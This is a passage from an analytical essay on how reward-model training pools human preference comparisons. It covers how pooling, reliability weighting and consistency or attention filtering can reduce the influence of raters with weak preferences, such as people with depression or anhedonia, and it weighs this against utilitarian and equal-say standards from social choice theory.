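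Aouad and colleagues also write that as a rater's preferences grow stronger, w(θ) × θ tends to zero, so training ignores the people who care most. That appears to be a mistake. The weight w does tend to zero, but θ grows in proportion, so their product levels off. Substituting y = sZ turns the pull into the area under the product of σ′(y) and the height of the bell curve at y/s. When s is very large, y/s is close to zero wherever σ′(y) is big enough to matter, so the height is close to its peak of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The total area under σ′ is 1, so the pull approaches that same value.

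Very confident raters therefore have the most influence, though much less than they would if utilities were summed. The correction matters for raters with low reward sensitivity because, if the original claim were true, they could have more influence than people who cared intensely.

Aouad and colleagues measured how far pooling departs from average utility in a simulation. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to play 200 people who had answered a long survey, and to give each one's chance of preferring one answer over another for 43,834 pairs. Standard reward training disagreed with the simulated group's average utility on about 12% of the pairs. When they made people's preferences vary about three and a half times as much, disagreement rose to 18%. Some of this disagreement probably came from limited training data, and a language model playing survey respondents may not reproduce how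 strongly real people feel. (The estimator in the paper's title, a change to the training formula, reduced the 12% to 8%.)

### The link to an old voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard reward training on pooled comparisons of many answers ranks those answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

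Borda counts can go against a majority even when everyone's preferences are equally strong. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and every rater always picks the answer they prefer. A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its Borda count, the average of these win rates, is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its Borda count is 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters like A best. Without C in the data, A would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this kind of pooling can pass over an answer that would beat every other one head to head. A group's favorite answer can thus lose because of which answers the developer chose to compare, even if the group's preferences aren't weak.

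The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes that raters always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. Under that assumption, a person's contribution to an answer's Borda count depends only on where that person ranks the answer. Halving all their utilities would leave the ranking unchanged, so a rater with anhedonia would have as much influence as anyone else. The loss of influence in the worked cases comes entirely from the Bradley–Terry assumption that people with weak preferences often pick the answer they like less.

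Raters can therefore gain influence by always choosing the answer they prefer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, when choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater's influence rises with the intensity of the preferences they report, which can make exaggeration worthwhile. A rater with a gap of 0.5 who picked the preferred answer every time would raise their pull from 0.24 to 1.

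Siththaranjan and colleagues were mainly worried about people with strong preferences. They imagine a chatbot that advises US students on college admissions and is trained on feedback from mostly wealthy customers. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly benefits the majority but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

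They identify some conditions under which pooling does rank answers by average utility, such as when raters differ only by random noise that is equally spread for every answer. A group that consistently prefers a different kind of answer breaks that condition.

### Why single comparisons cannot settle the matter

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if each rater makes only one comparison, a developer who wants to follow the summed-utility standard cannot in general correct the discount on strong preferences, however they analyse the choices.

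A simplified version of their argument uses two imaginary pools of raters. In the first, 10% prefer A by 4 and 90% prefer B by about 0.215. Each answer wins half the comparisons, but the average gap favours A by 0.21. In the second, 10% prefer B by 4 and 90% prefer A by about 0.215. Each answer again wins half the comparisons, but the average gap now favours B. The two datasets look identical, so no method of analysis can choose correctly for both pools, however many raters take part.

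Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion, the highest average utility a model could have achieved divided by the average utility it did achieve. They put every rater's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply the differences by a constant, which becomes the largest possible utility gap. If that constant is 4, no method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below 2.07, so in the worst case people get less than half the average utility they could have had.

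They compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which does not give each answer a single score. It looks for a mix of answers that would win at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the model could produce. Its worst-case distortion is also 2.07 when the largest gap is 4, and no method using single comparisons can guarantee less. For standard RLHF, their upper limit is 4.30 if training can change the model without limit. In practice, developers penalise large changes, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with the largest gap.

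The exponential case involves a third answer. The numbers below are an illustration based on the proof by Gölz and colleagues.

| Raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 1% | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Almost everyone prefers A to B, and A has far higher average utility (0.99 against 0.06). But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. B wins 1.24% of its comparisons with C, because of the 1% who love B, while A wins only 1.16%, so B gets the higher score. If the starting model hardly ever produces C, and the penalty keeps it that way, training moves the model toward B instead of A.

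In this example, a mild preference shared by 99% of raters loses to a strong one held by 1%, and the result fails both standards. The example is extreme, because C would have to be more than 500 times as common in the data as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues derive limits on how badly each method can do, but these are a poor guide to how it does on typical data.

Nash learning wouldn't change the worked cases above, because its advantage lies in handling more than two answers at once. With two answers, it also favours whichever one wins more than half of the pooled comparisons, so a rater with a gap of 0.5 still has 32% of the influence of a rater with a gap of 2.

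### More information about each rater

Asking the same person the same question several times would reveal more. A rater who picks A in 8 of 10 independent comparisons probably has a utility gap of about 1.4. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that enough repeats make it possible to rank AI models by average utility. If the difference between two models is halved, averaging the usual estimates can require four times as many repeats, while the paper's better methods require only a fixed number more.

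Existing datasets rarely contain that many repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of AI answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three each. Their proofs also assume that a rater's repeated choices are independent, but a rater may remember what they picked last time.

Response times could supply similar information without repeated choices, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show that choices and response times together can recover average utility even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. Standard preference datasets do not yet record these times. If raters with depression read slowly or are tired, their delays could also be mistaken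 for weak preferences.

These corrections could reduce the influence of raters with low reward sensitivity, such as people with anhedonia, even though researchers present them as fairer to diverse users. Both target average utility, so a rater with a quarter of the usual sensitivity would have 25% of the usual influence instead of 39%.

### If the cause is inconsistency

The analysis so far assumes that less reliable choices come from weak preferences. They could equally come from low choice consistency, as in the laboratory tasks. A rater who prefers an answer by 2 but has a quarter of the usual consistency has the same pull as a rater with the usual consistency who prefers it by 0.5. That pull is 32% of what the first rater would have with the usual consistency.

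Under the equal-say standard, both raters should have full weight, so the explanation makes no difference. Under the summed-utility standard, a rater whose preference is weak should have 25% of full weight and has slightly too much influence, but a rater whose preference is as strong as anyone else's should have full weight and has far too little influence.

The methods for recovering average utility don't solve this problem, because they assume that all raters choose equally consistently. Aiyer and Shao's proofs require every rater to have the same known consistency. Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters need the same amount of evidence before they decide, which they describe as equivalent to assuming a common consistency. With either method, a rater who chose less consistently than others could appear to care less.

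The laboratory research on depression has not distinguished between the two explanations either. If the second premise is true, and raters with depression pick their preferred answers less reliably, pooling underweights them by the equal-say standard. By the summed-utility standard, nobody can yet say whether they have too little influence or too much.

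## When weak or inconsistent choices are treated as poor quality

Pooling gives weak preferences less weight as a side effect. Developers can also lower a rater's weight on purpose, because some raters click carelessly or misread the question, and their answers make the reward model worse. A developer might drop raters who seem unreliable or weight each rater's answers by estimated reliability. But a rater whose preferences are real but weak can also seem unreliable, and would then lose influence through this adjustment as well as through pooling.

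### One shared reward, different consistency

Many reliability weights come from a small change to the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues describe a version in which each rater i has their own choice consistency, βᵢ:

P(A over B) = σ(βᵢ(r(A) − r(B)))

The score r is the same for every rater, so in this formula raters have the same preferences and differ only in how reliably they choose the higher-scoring answer. If answer A scores one point higher than B, a rater with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time and a rater with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

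If the assumption is true, it makes sense to rely more on the first rater. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much one choice reveals about the score difference, d. In this model it is

information = β² × σ(βd) × (1 − σ(βd))

At d = 1, a choice carries 0.42 units of information about d if the rater has β = 2 and 0.059 if the rater has β = 0.5, so one choice from the first rater is as informative as about seven from the second. The ratio rises to 16 when the answers are nearly tied, but it reverses when the comparison is easy. At d = 3, the more consistent rater picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, which reveals little about how much better it is, and a choice from the less consistent rater carries almost four times as much information.

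Liu and colleagues also describe methods that use β to choose which rater to ask. Such a method would send few close comparisons to a rater with a low β, so the data would contain fewer answers from that rater, each with less weight.

### What reliability weights do to a weak preference

The trouble starts when raters want different things. Suppose a developer has already estimated each rater's β, and now fits scores to a pair of answers on which raters disagree. The fit multiplies each rater's pull by their β, so the rule for pooled training becomes:

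A gets the higher score if β₁ tanh(g₁/2) + β₂ tanh(g₂/2) + … + βₙ tanh(gₙ/2) > 0

If a rater with anhedonia has utility gaps that are all a quarter of the usual size, their fitted β will also be a quarter of the usual value, because weak preferences and inconsistent choices look the same in the choice data. Under ordinary pooling, this rater had 32% of the usual influence, and multiplying that by a quarter leaves 8%.

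The table shows each rater's influence as a percentage of the influence of a rater with a gap of 2. This assumes that the fitted β is proportional to the size of a rater's gaps.

| Utility gap | Ordinary pooling | With reliability weights | Summed utility would give | Equal say would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 8% | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 61% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.6 | 87% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
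| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 127% | 253% | 200% | 100% |

Ordinary pooling gives people with weak preferences slightly more influence than the summed-utility standard would. Reliability weights give them less than either standard would, so even someone who thinks weaker preferences should count for less has a reason to object. The loss is moderate for a rater whose gaps are a fifth smaller than usual, which is roughly what the laboratory evidence on depression implies. That rater gets 70% of the usual influence, instead of the 80% or 100% that the two standards would give.

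### When disagreement looks like unreliability

A rater can get a low β without being inconsistent. Suppose every pair of answers differs by 2 in the shared scores. One rater's preferences match those scores on 80% of the pairs and are equally strong in the opposite direction on the other 20%, all from conversations about loneliness. This rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, compared with 88% for a rater whose preferences match on every pair. The fit therefore gives them a β of 0.49 instead of 1, and each of their choices counts for about half as much, whatever the topic.

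The example matters for depression because Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more symptoms talked to ChatGPT about loneliness more often. Liu and colleagues recognise that a single β per rater is restrictive and describe newer methods that let β vary with the type of prompt. These methods would restore this rater's weight on most topics, but would give them a β of zero or below on loneliness, removing their influence on the one topic where they disagree.

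A β below zero means the developer counts a rater's choices in reverse. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows this in order to use raters who always give the wrong answer. In simulations where the true reward was known, with three reliable raters and one who preferred the opposite, the method gave the reliable raters a trust value of about 0.84 and the other about −0.84, and it recovered the true reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who preferred the opposite, it got the reward backwards every time.

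The formula fits the choices equally well if the developer reverses both the reward and everyone's trust values, so the developer cannot tell from the choices alone which side is right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most raters are reliable. They call the raters on the other side adversarial, but a sincere person with the opposite taste would make the same choices. The method would then count that person's votes as support for the answers they rejected.

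Most people with unusual tastes disagree with the majority only on some topics, so their answers would more likely be ignored than reversed. Simulated raters who gave opposite answers only a quarter or half of the time ended up with trust values near zero or slightly positive. These experiments used computer-generated preferences and no language model, but Hosseini and colleagues name several methods, including RE-PO and RGPO, that estimate raters' reliability while training language models.

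### REALM and its known-answer tests

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model and estimate each rater's expertise at the same time. Nobody tells the system which answers are correct or which raters are good. For a question with K possible answers, it assumes that

P(rater i gives answer y) = eᵢ × P(model gives answer y) + (1 − eᵢ)/K

Here eᵢ is the rater's expertise, between 0 and 1. A rater with eᵢ = 1 answers as the model predicts, and a rater with eᵢ = 0 guesses at random. Expertise differs from β, whose effect depends on how far apart two answers are, but a low value of either means that the rater's answers barely change the model.

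REALM works well when there is a correct answer. Three of the tests used labels from real crowdworkers, who had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, how toxic comments were, and whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the workers who agreed most and least often with the correct labels. REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. With one label per comment, it raised a model's accuracy at spotting personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

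The researchers also simulated raters of known accuracy to see whether REALM could identify them. It ranked them correctly in every case. On questions with three to five options, it gave raters who were right 90% of the time values between 0.81 and 0.99. On questions with two options, it gave raters with the same accuracy only 0.28 to 0.44. The ideal value there is 0.8, because a rater who knows the answer 80% of the time and guesses the rest will be right 90% of the time. Preference comparisons also usually have two options, so REALM's estimates may be least accurate on the type of question that matters most for RLHF.

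A larger problem is that all these tests measured success by agreement with a correct label. Ghiasvand and colleagues aim to recover that label, and they distinguish their work from research that treats disagreement as information worth keeping. But there is no correct label for which of two condolence letters is more comforting, so a high value of e would show only that a rater agrees with the model's predictions.

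One test suggests that those predictions can come from what the model already knows. In two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, two of the three simulated raters chose the wrong option 90% of the time, so most labels were wrong. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training and 76% with REALM. The labels alone favoured the two bad raters, so the model probably used its existing knowledge to identify the good one. The smallest model knew too little to do this. It reached only 53% when trained on correct labels, and REALM improved on ordinary training by about one point.

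A model's prior knowledge is useful for judging raters' expertise on practical questions, such as how to unblock a drain. In matters of taste, relying on it could favour raters who share the model's existing leanings. If a model already tended towards cheerful answers, raters who preferred plain ones would get low expertise values, however consistent they were.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

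Ghafouri and colleagues examined what happens when a developer drops inconsistent raters. They used *PluriHarms*, in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI on a scale from 0 to 100. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. Then they divided it by the variance they would expect if they drew the same number of that person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than their ratings in general.

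This measure does not show whether people change their minds. The requests in *PluriHarms* range from harmless to clearly harmful by design, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Someone who rates five self-harm requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they differ in severity will look less consistent than someone who rates all five 90. This may partly explain why the less consistent half of raters scored requests 13 points lower on average.

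According to the study's main text, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The appendix gives a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The 18.6% figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

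Even 11% is probably more than a typical dataset would show, because *PluriHarms* was designed to take 64% of its requests from the middle of the harm range, where a small shift can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

For people with depression, it matters more who gets filtered out. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether 14 rater characteristics, including age, income, politics and three psychological factors, predicted inconsistency. None had a statistically significant effect. Of the variation that these characteristics left unexplained, about half came from differences between themes and only about a tenth from differences between raters. Inconsistency therefore seems to depend more on the theme than on the rater, which is another reason to doubt giving each rater a single reliability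 weight.

This is only indirect evidence against the concern that filtering removes a clinical group. The psychological factors came from questionnaires about values, morality, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI, none of which measured depression, anhedonia or addiction. The analysis also included only 97 raters. If they resembled US adults, about seven would have had a depressive episode in the past year, far too few to detect a difference of the size found in laboratory tasks.

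A more direct check is to ask raters the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, and excluding or reviewing anyone whose consistency falls below a threshold. They estimate that this would add about 5% to the cost of a typical project. They also suggest that raters who repeat their choices only about half the time probably have no preference. But a rater with a gap of 0.5 does have one, and in the Bradley–Terry model would make the same choice twice only 53% of the time. Twenty repeated items are too few to reliably distinguish that rater from one with no preference.

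A strict threshold can also turn a small average difference between groups into a large difference in how many raters are dropped from each. Suppose a company repeats 20 comparisons and drops anyone who makes the same choice again in fewer than 12 of them. About 1% of raters with gaps of 2 would fail. If depression reduced the gaps to 1.6, about 8% of raters with depression would fail, making them more than five times as likely as other raters to be dropped.

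### Attention checks and depression scores

Companies can also screen raters with questions that anyone paying attention should get right. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control questions on Amazon’s Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*, tested how such checks affect measured depression among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned workers to one of four versions of a survey on depression, anxiety and alcohol use, and workers who failed a check could not continue.

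One version had no checks. Another asked for the local emergency number and the name of a vegetable in a picture (an eggplant), to catch bots and people pretending to be in the US. A third tested honesty and attention by asking whether workers had recently done business in Latveria, a country that exists only in Marvel comics, and by telling them to ignore a question about their favourite colour and tick every box instead. The last version used all these checks.

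| Checks | Workers rejected | Depression score (0–27) | Alcohol score (0–46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Bots and location | 55 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| Honesty and attention | 189 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| All | 210 | 7.1 | 9.3 |

Because assignment was random, the checks must have caused the lower scores. Agley and colleagues offer two explanations and say they cannot choose between them. Careless workers may have given answers that made them look depressed when they were not, or people who were depressed may have failed the checks more often. Only the second explanation would mean that quality control removes people with depression from a pool of raters.

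The published figures allow a rough estimate of how people who would fail the honesty and attention checks score. The checks rejected 189 workers and passed 270, so about 41% failed, and the group without checks should have contained a similar share of people who would have failed. That group averaged 10.2 for depression. If the rest of its members averaged 7.2, like the workers who passed, those who would have failed must have averaged about 14.6. Someone clicking at random would average 13.5. The same calculation gives 11.3 for anxiety, where the midpoint of the scale is 10.5, and 20.1 for alcohol, where the midpoint is 23.

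Random clicking would produce scores near the middle of all three scales. A group with moderate depression, considerable anxiety and risky drinking could produce them too, but it would have to make up two-fifths of the workers. The distribution of depression scores also suggests carelessness. Without checks, the scores fell almost evenly on either side of the middle, and adding checks brought them closer to the usual pattern, in which most people score low.

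Better evidence comes from people whose symptoms researchers knew about independently. In *An observational treatment study of metacognition in anxious-depression*, participants answered long questionnaires with attention checks, such as an instruction to select "A little". The share who failed at least one check was 8.3% in online therapy, 9.8% among people taking antidepressants and 8.0% in the control group. If depression made people much more likely to fail, the treatment groups should have done clearly worse. However, only seven controls failed, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. People who seek treatment and join a study may also be unusually conscientious.

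Siritzky, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, warn that attention checks can disproportionately remove certain groups, such as people with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They use real data to show how these checks can skew the hidden traits of the remaining sample. But researchers cannot easily use questionnaires to find out who was removed, because people who ignore an attention check have probably answered the other questions carelessly too.

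Carelessness probably explains most of the drop in depression scores, and simple attention checks probably exclude few people because of depression. Consistency filters may exclude more, because raters can pass an attention check just by reading the question, but to answer repeated questions consistently they also need a fairly strong preference. Ghafouri and colleagues report that many raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, so a company that added a consistency filter would remove more people. No published study appears to have tested whether depression is more common among these additional people.

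## Whether a weaker preference has a weaker claim

Suppose researchers found that raters with anhedonia choose less consistently because they care less which of two jokes or poems is better. These raters would not be careless or mistaken, but pooling would still give them less weight than other people. The fourth premise of the argument is that giving them less weight is wrong. Supporters of the equal-say standard accept this premise, but supporters of the summed-utility standard reject it.

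### The argument for counting intensity

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles are coherent, in the sense that the person acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function.
2. The group's preferences should be coherent in the same sense.
3. If nobody prefers either of two options, the group shouldn't either, and if everybody prefers one of them, so should the group.

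Harsanyi proved that the group's utility, W, must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

A supporter of equal say has to reject the second premise, because majority preferences can be cyclic and no utility function can represent a cycle. Rejecting it isn't absurd, since a group is not a person and a fair vote might be worth having even if its results are sometimes inconsistent.

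The theorem also does not determine the weights (a₁, a₂ and so on). *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares this to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more. How much a rater with anhedonia counts depends on these weights. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change which gambles they would take, so someone who came to feel everything a quarter as strongly would gamble exactly as before. Making their weight four times as large would offset the smaller utilities and leave W unchanged. The theorem therefore gives no reason to reduce this person's influence.

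Harsanyi argued for equal weights in a different way. He imagined someone choosing for society with an equal chance of being anyone in it, and argued that this person would maximise average utility. The chooser has to imagine having other people's feelings as well as their circumstances. They would mind a dull answer less as the rater with anhedonia than as other raters, so they would give more weight to the people who mind it more.

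The case for giving weak preferences less weight rests on this thought experiment, not on the theorem. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen finds it very unclear what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be, and he doubts that such a choice would settle what is right for people who do know.

### Comparing feelings between people

Many economists have denied that anyone can compare two people's feelings. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Lionel Robbins made the objection influential in 1932. He argued that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction, so comparing people's satisfaction is a value judgement rather than a scientific finding.

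Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that we make these comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will think about which friend would enjoy it most. He argues that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and psychological characteristics, through laws that are the same for everyone. We know little about those laws and our estimates will often be wrong, but they are still meaningful.

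Harsanyi allows an exception. If a group of people claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may be unable to tell whether they enjoy it intensely or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, but raters produce thousands of them when they compare poems, jokes or tones of voice.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues against the view that a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer, whatever they feel about it. On that view, we can say that one person has their top preference, another has their bottom one, and a third is somewhere between. Hausman argues that to compare people more precisely, we have to use the zero–one rule, which gives everyone's best option a value of 1 and everyone's worst option a value of 0. He considers this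 rule unfair, so he concludes that the view of well-being must be wrong.

The zero–one rule would remove the effect of reduced reward sensitivity. Suppose one rater values three answers at 0, 1 and 4, and a rater with anhedonia values them at 0, 0.25 and 1. After rescaling, both have values of 0, 0.25 and 1, so they have the same influence. This may help the rater with anhedonia, but the rule can also be unfair, because it would give the same influence to someone whose worst answer is a flat joke and someone whose worst answer is dangerous advice about insulin.

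In a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub disputes Hausman's claim that no other comparison is possible. She also argues that if a theory of well-being must support fair comparisons, other plausible theories fail too.

### Counting noticeable differences

Adding up utilities requires a common unit, and Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed one in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Psychologists of the time studied sensation by finding the smallest increase in a weight or a light that a person could notice. Edgeworth extended the idea to pleasure and treated the smallest noticeable increase as equal for everyone. By this measure, if two answers differ by three such steps for one rater and by one step for another, the first rater's preference counts three times as much.

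Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, revived the proposal. They assume that a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > δ

where δ is the just noticeable difference. Psychologists typically set it at the difference a person detects 75% of the time. A coffee drinker can't taste one extra grain of sugar, but enough grains make a difference, and counting the noticeable steps between two cups measures how strongly the person prefers one of them.

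Argenziano and Gilboa then add a moral axiom they call Consistency. When a change affects only one person, society should prefer it if that person does, and should have no preference if that person can't tell the difference. They prove that society must then divide each person's utility by that person's δ and add up the results, at least for options that are whole numbers of steps apart. They call this principle "one person, one jnd" (just noticeable difference). Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses Edgeworth's unit to reach a similar result from an axiom about majorities instead.

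*Perception-Theoretic Foundations* presents this as a way to compare people using only their choices, while *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* maintains that choices are not enough to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Both are partly right, because choices can show how many noticeable steps lie between two answers for each rater, but not that a step matters equally to both raters. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that treating the steps as equally important requires a further assumption.

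The Bradley–Terry model has a very similar unit. A rater picks their preferred answer 75% of the time when the utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Every rater's just noticeable difference is therefore 1.10 Bradley–Terry units, and adding up utility gaps in those units means following Edgeworth. A gap of 2 is about 1.8 noticeable differences, while a gap of 0.5 is less than half of one, which counts as no preference in Argenziano and Gilboa's basic model.

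The unit of utility comes from the randomness in people's choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry formula follows if random noise from a Gumbel distribution is added to the utility of each answer. Aouad and colleagues assume that this noise has the same distribution for everyone, and they cite Harsanyi to justify maximising average utility. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify using noise as the unit for comparing people, because people can choose inconsistently even when they feel strongly.

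A developer who pools comparisons treats two people with the same choice rate as caring equally, usually without giving a reason. Pooling differs from Edgeworth's approach only in that it compresses the larger gaps in value between options.

Even for a single person, choice rates can be a bad guide to how much something matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Because the choice rates are almost the same, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements almost the same importance.

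### When a disability reduces a person's share

Argenziano and Gilboa think that counting noticeable differences often matches people's moral intuitions. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between the car and the shop, while other drivers hardly would, so the disabled driver should get the nearest parking space. Anhedonia would instead remove noticeable differences, so the same rule would count against the person who has it.

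Edgeworth accepted this kind of result, concluding that people with more capacity for pleasure should have more means. He thought that supposed differences in capacity gave some support to the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. These examples are a good reason to distrust confident estimates of who feels more. He made an exception for extreme scarcity, writing that in a famine even people with unequal capacities should get equal shares, because no refined pleasure could make up for starvation.

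Sen's best-known objection to adding up utilities concerns a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". Suppose they share an income of 100, the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of their income, and the disabled person's is half the square root of theirs.

| Way of dividing the income | Disabled person's income | Pleasure-wizard's income | Disabled person's utility | Pleasure-wizard's utility | Total utility |
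|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
| Highest total utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Equal utilities | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Maximising the total takes 30 from the disabled person and gives it to someone who was already twice as well off. Sen describes the disabled person as doubly worse off, because they get less utility from each unit of income and also receive less income. A rater with anhedonia could be in the same position if they enjoy every answer less and also have less influence over which answers the model gives.

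The parallel holds only for people who are worse off and also gain less from an improvement. Sen notes that these two disadvantages need not go together. A person with depression who takes little pleasure in jokes might still gain more than most people from a kind reply at a bad moment. Adding up utilities would then give that person extra influence over how the model replies.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains so much more from everything than other people do that maximising total utility would mean sacrificing everyone else to it. Suppose one rater is like this and prefers answer A by 100, while the other raters have dulled feelings and each prefer B by 0.5. Under the summed-utility standard, A would win even against 199 of them, because their preferences add up to only 99.5.

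Pooling limits a utility monster's influence because no rater's pull can exceed 1, however strong their preference. Five raters with gaps of 0.5 are enough to outweigh it. But it takes four of them to outweigh an ordinary rater with a gap of 2, so pooling protects people with dulled feelings, such as those with severe anhedonia, much better from utility monsters than from ordinary raters.

Supporters of summed utility can reply that there is nothing wrong with giving things to the people who will enjoy them most. Giving a concert ticket to a friend who loves Mozart does not wrong another friend who finds him boring. Argenziano and Gilboa consider a harder case, in which a good bottle of wine and a poor one are divided between an expert and a novice. Their rule gives the expert the good bottle, which seems unfair if the expert developed a refined palate by being able to afford good wine.

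Their answer is to count noticeable differences over time. If drinking good wine would teach the novice to appreciate it, society may do better by giving the novice some now, so that two people can enjoy it later. This argument works less well for anhedonia. It is a reason to treat the illness, but not to give people more influence while they have it, unless better answers would help them recover.

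### A drug that dulls feeling

Suppose Ana and Ben rank every answer the same way, and Ben's feelings about each answer are as strong as Ana's. Ben then starts taking a medicine that reduces all his feelings to a quarter of their strength. His opinion of the answers hasn't changed, but if his utility gap between two answers was 2, it is now 0.5, and pooling gives him about a third of Ana's influence on that pair.

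A supporter of equal say would object that Ben has done nothing to lose influence. A supporter of summed utility would answer that a bad reply now bothers Ben less, so sparing him one matters less. That answer is reasonable if Ben takes the medicine all the time. But if he takes it only during working hours and talks to the chatbot in the evening, his ratings understate how much bad replies will bother him then. He would have too little influence even by the summed-utility standard.

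Under summed utility, the intensity that matters is therefore what people feel when they use the model, not when they rate it. The distinction could be important if depression dulls anticipation more than enjoyment, as the snack experiment suggested. A rater with depression might then see little difference between two weekend plans but still enjoy one much more than the other.

Recovery raises a similar problem. A woman might rate answers during a depressive episode, recover, and then look through her old choices. She might agree with all of them but now feel more strongly about them. If the model she helped train is still in use, how strongly she felt while ill was a poor measure of what she would gain from it. Adding up her utility over the whole period would give her more weight than her ratings did.

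This reasoning helps only people who recover. The longer an illness lasts, the more accurately a person's dulled ratings reflect what they will feel, and the stronger the summed-utility case for giving those ratings less influence. Someone with lifelong anhedonia would get the least influence. I think this is the hardest result for a supporter of summed utility to accept, because it means that a more severe symptom is a reason to listen less to the person who has it.

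### The case for equal say, and what it ignores

Many people have to live with the same model. The main premise of the case for equal say is that each of them is entitled to a say because the model affects them, however strongly they feel. A second, practical premise is that strong feelings are hard to verify and easy to exaggerate. If both premises are true, developers should count each person's preference once.

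Sen's discussion of wages supports the central premise. A woman can demand the same pay as the men in her job because she does the same work, without having to show that lower pay would make her less happy than they are. Similarly, a rater with anhedonia might claim an equal say without showing that they would suffer from having less. The analogy is imperfect because most raters stand in for a much larger number of users. Giving each rater an equal say gives each user an equal say only if the raters resemble the users.

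The most serious objection to equal say is that it lets people who are nearly indifferent outvote people in urgent need. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer a chatbot that doesn't ask how they are feeling, while the other 40%, who are often desperately lonely, strongly prefer one that does. Under equal say, the chatbot stops asking. People with depression could easily be among the 40%, since those with more symptoms look to ChatGPT for support more often. Equal say would then protect their influence over jokes but reduce it in the conversations they may care about most.

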